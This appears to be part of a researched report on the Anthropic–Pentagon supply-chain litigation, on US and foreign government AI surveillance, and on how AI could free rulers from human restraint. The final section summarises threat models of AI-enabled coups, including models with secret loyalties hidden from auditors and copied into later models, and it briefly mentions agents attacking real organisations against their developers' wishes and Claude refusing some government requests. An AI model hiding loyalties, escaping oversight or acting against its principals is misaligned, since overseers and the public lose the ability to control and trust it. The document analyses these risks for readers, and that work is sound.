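| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
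| Government actions under review | The designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim, 27 August | The government won 2–1, 25 September |

Each court had to consider whether the designation before it was arbitrary, whether the law allowed it, and whether officials had followed the required procedure. Judges normally defer to the government on these questions when national security is involved. The test for retaliation against speech, which Lin applied, is harder for the government to pass. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, officials must prove that they would have imposed the same punishment without that speech, not just that they could have.

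Lin was also reviewing the orders from Trump and Hegseth, so she had much more evidence of anger to consider. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower step that looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. The two courts could therefore have reached different results even if they had agreed on the facts.

### Where the judges disagreed

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in the years before. After the designation, officials kept working with Anthropic, including on its powerful Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared sabotage.

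She also found that the Pentagon had misapplied the law. Congress wrote it to stop hidden sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the file contained no such discussion. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic.

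The Pentagon's technical case changed during the lawsuit. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and can't see what the Pentagon asks it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware, ABC News reports. They had a point, because testers can't prove that any developer's model is free of hidden flaws. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others, so its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

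In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgement. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

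Lin had considered similar incidents and thought they proved little. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

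How much these incidents matter depends on how the law defines a supply-chain risk. If the definition requires an enemy with bad intentions, a model that sometimes refuses a task is an unreliable product rather than a risk. But a supplier with strong principles may qualify if the definition covers "any person" who might interfere with a product, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over that definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

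The evidence for Lin's view of the motive is strong, because the Pentagon explicitly counted press statements against Anthropic in its memo. Her argument is weaker on what would have happened if Anthropic had refused quietly. She notes that the Pentagon had tolerated the two restrictions for two years, but Hegseth's January order ended that tolerance for every supplier. Anthropic might well have lost its military contracts even if it had refused quietly. But a quiet refusal seems much less likely to have led the president to ban Claude from agencies that deal with housing finance or nuclear safety.

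The rulings can remain in effect together, at least for now. The government can't enforce Trump's order to all agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

Both cases may still be unresolved. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.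 In California, the government had appealed a temporary order that Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Should a supplier decide how the military uses AI?

The government holds that elected officials, not a vendor, should decide how the military uses its lawful tools. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even a company that knows its model well may know very little about the war in which soldiers are using it.

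In the most troubling example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but no commander should have to call a supplier during an attack. A military that depends on a product has good reason to reject such terms.

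The concern that a company could veto a military operation justifies buying from someone else. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could not have vetoed an operation. The argument would be stronger if the country needed a model that only one developer could provide. Even then, Congress could decide in advance when the government may compel a company to supply a model, so that the official who wants it doesn't make that decision alone.

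The appeal to democracy also depends on which elected officials decide. Congress is elected too, and it limited the secretary's power to exclude suppliers. An executive that stretches those limits takes a decision away from Congress as well as from a company.

Anthropic's principle is that a seller may refuse a buyer's terms, and explain why in public, without punishment. The right to explain has much firmer legal support than the right to refuse. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Judge Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech. Under Lin's reasoning, a company that refuses quietly has a weaker constitutional claim than one that explains its refusal publicly, although it can still argue that officials misused the procurement law.

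Anthropic's principle would also protect refusals that many people would dislike, such as a developer refusing to help defend the country against missiles because its owners opposed the president. If other suppliers exist, the public may have to tolerate this, as it tolerates engineers who won't work on weapons. Without that tolerance, officials could use government contracts to decide which opinions a company may express. When Judge Lin asked at a hearing whether officials could lawfully end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

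### What "lawful" leaves open

A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes is a weaker limit on the government than it appears in the two disputed areas, autonomous weapons and surveillance. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. On surveillance, the law allows agencies to buy some data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Congress wrote much of that law when analysing so much data would have required a large staff.

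Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. A court can correct them only if someone with the right to sue finds out what happened. The clause therefore lets the government settle most doubtful cases in its own favour.

In the long term, Congress should update the law, which would meet the government's objection to unelected companies making the rules. Until it does, a supplier's terms may be the only written limit on a particular use.

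Contract terms are a weak check on the military. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's requests or block a prohibited use, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. If the military spied on a citizen in breach of the contract, the citizen would struggle to enforce it because they hadn't signed it. A company can also change its terms, and Anthropic had already loosened its own for national security users.

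Competition weakens them further. Suppose four developers have models good enough for some task, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing it. The chance that all four refuse is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

If punishing one developer makes the others less willing to refuse, so that each of the four has only a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse falls to about 6%. The government needs only one to agree. Private contract terms can delay a government and, as Anthropic's did, start a public argument. But they can't replace laws or procurement rules that bind both the government and every supplier.

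### A security power in a contract dispute

Congress gave the Pentagon a fast procedure for excluding suppliers because a hidden saboteur might do great damage during a long hearing. Hegseth used it against a company that had objected publicly and offered to help the Pentagon replace it. Lin found that the government invoked security to punish criticism. Even if the D.C. Circuit is right that the dispute was about a contract term, officials used a security power to settle a disagreement they could have ended by changing suppliers.

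The courts only partly limited the damage. Judge Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing on 26 March, four weeks after they began, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration was reportedly letting employees and contractors keep using Claude. Her final ruling took six months. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which is still in place. According to the Clearinghouse, the court considered the harm to one company "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict.

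Some of the pressure worked without any legal basis. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, but they wouldn't agree to a court order against the ban. Before Lin stopped it, several law firms had suggested that contractors reconsider their ties with the company. Contractors had good reason to listen, because the Pentagon could decline to hire them again without saying why.

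Anthropic survived this well. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation kept growing, though Lin replied that her temporary order had protected the company by then. A smaller supplier might have given in before a judge considered its case. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling leaves every federal contractor less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court and so has an interest in the outcome, but its concern would be justified if the definition doesn't require hostile intent.

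Safety regulation also works less well if companies doubt that compliance will protect them. In Lin's reading, the government admitted in one of its court filings that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment just by accepting the Pentagon's terms on the final day, because officials would still have feared that the company might secretly alter its models.

Whoever holds Michael's post is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is to build the Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system. Developers will have to decide how candidly to report incidents to the same office that wrote the memo against Anthropic.

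## How do governments already use AI to watch and police people?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans partly because Amodei thought AI had changed what lawfully obtained data can reveal. Governments have long been able to get far more information than they could read. Phone companies, banks and public agencies keep records on nearly everyone, but officials used to have to go through them by hand, so agencies mostly looked at people they already suspected.

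East Germany spent heavily on watching its general population. Its secret police, the Stasi, eventually had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, according to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026). At the same ratio, the United States would need about six million employees and informants.

Software could do most of that reading. Suppose a person sends and receives 10,000 words a day, and a cheap language model can read a million words for 20 cents. Reading that person's messages for a year costs

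10,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.20 = $0.73

The reading would cost about $250 million for all 340 million Americans. That is less than 1% of the 2025 budget of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* puts that budget at $28.7 billion.

The government would still have to obtain the messages and act on what the software found. Suppose one American in 100,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 99% of dangerous people but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3,400 dangerous people and 3.4 million harmless ones. Police who have to justify each arrest to a judge could do little with such a list, but a government that mainly wants to frighten its critics might be satisfied with it.

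In documented cases, US agencies link records that people gave to different offices for different reasons, and use software to turn them into leads. This is narrower than reading the whole population's private messages, which no public evidence shows a US agency doing.

### Linked records and immigration enforcement

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share more of their data. That summer the IRS gave ICE addresses for about 47,000 of the 1.28 million people ICE had asked about. A federal judge halted the arrangement in November, finding it probably unlawful.

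The best-documented case involves Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people. In December 2025 another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, let health officials give ICE basic details about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued over the data sharing. In January the officials sent much more. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), an NPR story, reports that one file covered millions of people, including legal residents, and that a second file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, a data analytics company.

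Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, and ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received. In July the government admitted in court that health officials had sent ICE the large file again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted that copy without using it for enforcement, but the government also admitted that a wider search had found the January version still in the hands of half a dozen ICE users. An ICE official told the court that the agency couldn't promise it had found every copy. Palantir did not say whether it had deleted its own copy.

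Palantir also supplies software for using such data. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes an ICE tool that maps possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. The site later published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir has a separate $30 million contract to build a platform called ImmigrationOS for ICE.

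The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, confirms that ELITE exists, extracts addresses and produces leads. The claim that officers also use it to choose which neighbourhoods to raid comes from internal ICE material and an official's testimony. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that DHS doesn't classify ELITE as "high-impact", on the grounds that its output is not a principal basis for decisions that affect people. That reasoning is hard to accept, because ELITE helps decide which homes officers visit.

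The January 2026 DHS inventory lists 238 uses of AI, almost 40% more than the one released six months earlier. Many are mundane, such as checking whether an identity photo is usable. But Hendrix found that more than 80% of the fields about risk management were empty, so the public can see that a tool exists but not whether anyone tested it.

### A face scan in the street

Since May 2025, immigration agents have used an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search for matches in government databases. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. WIRED counted about 100,000 uses in the field by February 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Nobody can opt out, and EPIC (2025) says DHS keeps the data for 15 years,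 even for citizens.

The main dispute is over how much weight agents give to a match. WIRED reported that the app can't reliably verify who someone is, and 404 Media documented a raid in which it misidentified the same woman twice. Yet ICE has called the app's results "definitive". A report summarised by Biometric Update alleges that an agent may trust the app's result over a birth certificate. If so, a misidentified citizen has no document that could correct the error on the spot.

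Agents relied on the app during a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that they made 4,000 arrests during the operation. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app's use and its errors fall most heavily on Black migrants. The concern is reasonable because facial recognition has often performed worse on darker skin, but testing the claim would require DHS to release data on scans and errors by race.

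A scan can also have consequences long after the encounter. Court records from a Maine lawsuit involving people who observed ICE operations show how ICE's records on a person can feed into border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Courts can order agencies to stop such practices, but agencies don't always comply. In January 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases.

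### Screening what visa holders say

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Three months later the department told student visa applicants to make their accounts public. US border officers also have a tool that translates posts, recognises images and suggests other accounts the same person may have. DHS says analysts check the tool's results and don't act based only on them.

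At a trial in Boston that July, officials gave more detail about how the government had chosen its targets. They testified that a homeland security team had worked through about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists, and had written reports on more than 100 people. In September Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over their political speech.

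The evidence that officials punished speech is much stronger than the evidence that they used AI to find the speakers. In the cases that came out at trial, officials found the speakers mainly through a private website and a team of analysts. With AI, the same team could examine every visa holder instead of a few thousand people activists had already named.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

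The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. For decades, courts assumed that this protection did not cover records people had shared with a company. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location. In *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, it extended the exception to a much shorter period. The Court held that police investigating a robbery had conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's location data from Google, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

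Both cases concerned data that police had compelled a company to hand over. No court has directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy the same kind of data, so agencies still buy it without one.

Location data often comes from ordinary apps, such as weather apps. A data broker may pay the developer to include code that collects the phone's location. Brokers can also get locations from the automated auctions that decide which ad a phone displays, because these auctions send the phone's details to many bidders. Venntel, a broker that sells to the government, has advertised more than 15 billion location points a day from over 250 million devices. Babel Street sells a search tool that lets an analyst draw a line around a place, list the phones that were there and see where they were before and afterwards.

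These records carry an advertising number instead of a name, and ICE has argued in an internal memo that this distinguishes them from the data in *Carpenter*. The argument is weak, because a phone's location at night and during working hours usually reveals who owns it. Resch cites a 2013 study in which four locations, each with a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

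The DHS inspector general found in 2023 that the border agency, ICE and the Secret Service had all broken the department's privacy policies when buying or using phone location data. Border officials had run more than 55,000 searches in two years, and one employee had used the data to track coworkers. ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using the data, but in autumn 2025 it signed a $2.3 million contract with PenLink, whose tools include a search engine for phone locations.

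In 2023 the FBI's director said the bureau had no plans to buy location data beyond an old pilot project, but in March 2026 his successor, Kash Patel, told senators that it was buying data that can track Americans and that this had produced "some valuable intelligence". In *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Uren (2026) accepts that the FBI may be using the data responsibly but points out that Congress has no way to know whether it is.

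Police now seem to use some purchased or collected data in their ordinary work. 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Cushing (2026) calls this a search for pretexts. The reporting comes from one outlet, so it is less certain than the inspector general's findings.

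*Chatrie* makes the government's position harder to defend. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that people should have the same right when police buy their data as when police demand it. They also think a court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because people can rarely challenge purchases that the government keeps secret, and *Chatrie* took seven years. The ruling leaves other questions open, such as whether police need a warrant to use face recognition to identify everyone at a protest.

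### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies make US companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures once a year. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target wrote to an American, the agencies got that message too, and the FBI could search the collected messages for an American's communications without a warrant.

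Congress spent the spring of 2026 arguing over those searches. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law for three years (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The bill had no warrant requirement, and the Senate didn't take it up. Both chambers agreed on a 45-day extension instead (The Washington Times, 2026). A Senate vote on a further extension failed on 5 June when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

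The strong surveillance law that the Trump administration wanted lapsed partly because legislators didn't trust the administration to use it properly. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing finance official, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily.

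The collection continues anyway, because the court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, so companies must still comply. After about 17 March 2027, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to persuade the court that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

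Supporters of FISA Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". One plan is to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but by 18 November negotiators hadn't decided whether to. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the proposed warrant rule would protect only Americans, so agencies could still search foreigners' messages without a warrant.

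### China: does surveillance suppress protest?

In China, courts and newspapers can't restrain how the police use the same technology. In the western region of Xinjiang, a police data platform combined checkpoint records, phone data and personal files to flag people as suspicious. According to documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put 706 in criminal detention.

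The strongest quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, picked out purchases of facial recognition, and matched these to 9,267 episodes of unrest that news sources recorded between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

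It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that buy cameras also differ in wealth and policing. The economists therefore used the weather, since people protest more on pleasant days and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Pleasant weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The technology seems to suppress protest, although the data can't fully distinguish fewer protests from fewer news reports about them.

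Companies that won police contracts later wrote more software, including for private customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other. This weakens the case that authoritarian governments will fall behind in AI because they restrict their citizens. In a later paper, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly when they faced unrest.

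Language models may help governments censor posts that older software missed. That software searched for banned words, which people avoided with puns and nicknames. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a model that would flag posts about sensitive topics, including political satire and complaints about corrupt police. The material mentioned "public opinion work", a Chinese government term for censorship and propaganda, but nobody has established who built the system or whether it was used.

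### Robodebt

A government can also harm its citizens through automation without intending to repress anyone. In 2015 Australia's welfare agency began a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, later known as Robodebt. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. Where the two didn't match, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

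For example, a student might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits. The student's annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counted that average as undeclared income for the fortnights on benefits, and the student was told to repay money unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

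Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand, but by late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 notices a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Tribunal members also ruled against it from 2017, but the department didn't appeal, so their unpublished decisions attracted little attention. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged a debt in court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid.

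The court that approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, which heard from the families of people who had killed themselves, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

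Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and it still took more than four years to stop. A complex model would be harder for a claimant to challenge. The Dutch tax authority used such a model to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor. The wider scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

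### Where the rules stop

The EU's AI Act binds governments as well as companies. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Police may scan faces in public in real time only for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve the scan in advance.

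None of this applies to a system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so a private company working for an intelligence service is also exempt. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, which gave the legislators little choice, but the limits of the exemption are hard to enforce. A government could call a protest movement a security threat to justify scanning the crowd. Someone in the crowd would have to discover the scan before a court could decide whether the exemption applied.

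Police systems that the Act does cover also get less public scrutiny. Developers must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but those for policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty covers public authorities by default and lets each country decide how to apply it to companies, so it is stricter on governments than on companies, except in security. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence entirely. Governments promise that their security work will still respect human rights law, which binds them, but secret programmes are difficult to challenge. The DHS inventory has a similar gap, because it covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses.

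### The case for state use

Governments have good reasons to use these tools. Criminals and hostile states use AI too, and a police force that can't search a suspect's seized phone quickly may miss a victim who is still in danger. Senator Tom Cotton argues that if anyone can buy location data, the FBI should be able to buy it to catch a child abuser or a cartel leader. The argument is strongest when police have identified a suspect, but in those cases they could usually get a warrant.

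Some benefits are well documented. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The cameras compare each face with a short list of wanted people, which helps keep errors down. If the software wrongly matched two different faces once in a billion comparisons, a scan against a list of 10,000 faces would produce a false match about once in 100,000 scans. A search of all 1.2 billion images behind Mobile Fortify would produce more than one per scan on average. London's results are therefore weak evidence about the safety of the American app.

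Arrests also don't prove that crime fell. A 2019 review of 40 years of research on security cameras found that crime fell by about 13% where they were installed. The drop was mostly in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violence. Trials of software that predicts where crimes will happen have had mixed results. One in Los Angeles reported 7.4% less crime, but some of the researchers had a stake in the company that sold the software. An independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect.

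The evidence on fraud is more encouraging. The US Treasury said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. This is the Treasury's own figure, but recovered money is easier to count than prevented crime. A bank can also check a suspicious cheque without looking into anyone's private life.

In defence and intelligence, most of the evidence is secret. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That suggests the collection is valuable, but it doesn't show how much the agencies could have learned in other ways, and it is little help in judging the value of searching the data for Americans. The federal privacy board concluded in 2023 that the programme as a whole was valuable, but that it had seen little justification for the FBI's nearly five million searches for Americans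 between 2019 and 2022. By the FBI's count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

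## How could more capable AI free rulers from the people who now restrain them?

Some of what the public knows about ICE's targeting software came from internal government documents and an official's testimony. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to fund it, and any of these people can talk to a journalist, delay an order or refuse it. Several writers now argue that AI could do enough of this work to free rulers from depending on them, but they disagree about how capable the AI would have to be.

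Employees and officers can restrain a government by exposing its abuses. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists American scandals that came to light this way, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

A project that needs fewer people is less likely to leak. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do work that used to take 2,000. Suppose an unlawful project shrank by the same proportion, and that each person on it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that somebody does so is

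1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86% with 2,000 people

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% with 20 people

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real employees influence each other. But even a partly automated agency could keep secrets that a fully human one could not.

### Coups with little human help

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have one, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection if it surpassed top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. The paper identifies three sources of danger.

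The most direct way is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one leader or small group even when their orders conflict with the law. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but a developer could train it into software. Forethought also expects pressure against this, because legislators and the press would watch military AI closely. But a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that military robots follow his orders. If an army buys such robots during a crisis, and engineers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, nobody may notice the gap until a president gives an unlawful order.

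The gap is hard to close even when everyone acts in good faith. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what the law requires, and few generals would want a weapon that decides the question itself. Even a partly automated army could be dangerous, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could use an automated army and police force to suppress later uprisings, so power seized with these machines could become permanent.

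A secret loyalty would be harder to guard against. The system would appear to serve the institution that bought it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to hide a purpose until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought an executive would struggle to put a secret loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing. But if AI did most of the work of building new AI, an executive could give the instruction without telling another person, and each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. Outside auditors with weaker AI than the company's might not find it.

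Exclusive access to the most powerful models could be dangerous even if the government used little AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. Caution can also concentrate power. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, and withholding a model that is very good at hacking keeps it from criminals but also leaves that ability in fewer hands. Within a company, the rules that restrict ordinary staff may not bind the chief executive, and researchers whom AI has replaced would lose their access altogether.

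| Danger | Who could benefit most | What institutions must have deployed | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Heads of state, military leaders, company executives | AI in place of many soldiers, officials or staff | The systems follow a leader's orders even against the law |
| Secret loyalty | Company executives | Compromised AI in the government or military | Auditors fail to detect it |
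| Exclusive access | Company executives, senior officials | Possibly nothing outside the developer | A small group has a large lead and few people can see how it uses it |

These dangers also make each other worse. AI that openly obeys a company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into models that the army later buys. Exclusive access to the best AI would help the executive hide this from auditors. Forethought describes a fictional US government project in 2030 whose director replaces the researchers with AI, gives every later model a secret loyalty, and then orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

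Most of this is a forecast. Forethought wrote that all three dangers need AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but no army has replaced most of its soldiers with robots. The break-ins of 2026 also suggest that developers can't yet make agents reliably obey anyone, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted its models to attack real organisations. Forethought thinks the danger remains, because a leader might attempt a coup with systems that only seemed obedient, and those systems might later take power themselves. That is possible, but a leader who knows about the break-ins has a good reason not to rely on such systems for a coup.

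An elected leader who gradually weakens the checks on his power needs much less. Forethought points out that obedient software in an electoral commission or a prosecutor's office could help him without any robots. Rozenshtein's lecture is about this slower route.

### Are the limits on presidents practical or constitutional?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that today's AI, or AI slightly better, could transform the US presidency. The executive branch employs nearly three million people, more than any president can supervise. In 1952 President Truman predicted that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein concludes that "the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional", and describes five ways AI could remove that constraint.

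The first way is through emergency power. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, which was tolerable because most emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could let hostile states attack banks and power grids constantly, and surveillance set up for one attack would stay in place for the next. But presidents already govern under more than 40 continuing national emergencies, so AI would worsen an old problem.

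Rozenshtein also describes a legal argument for the total enforcement that Bullock and colleagues feared. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but the Supreme Court has let agencies choose which violations to pursue, partly because they lack the resources to pursue them all. If software could find every expired visa, a president could claim a right, or even a duty, to act on each one. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases, so full enforcement would punish people much more harshly than Congress intended.

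AI could also help rulers spread propaganda. The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government may say, and AI would let a White House send every citizen a different message at almost no cost. Leaked documents describe a system built by the Chinese company GoLaxy that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. The documents are good evidence that governments want such tools, but weaker evidence that the messages change many minds.

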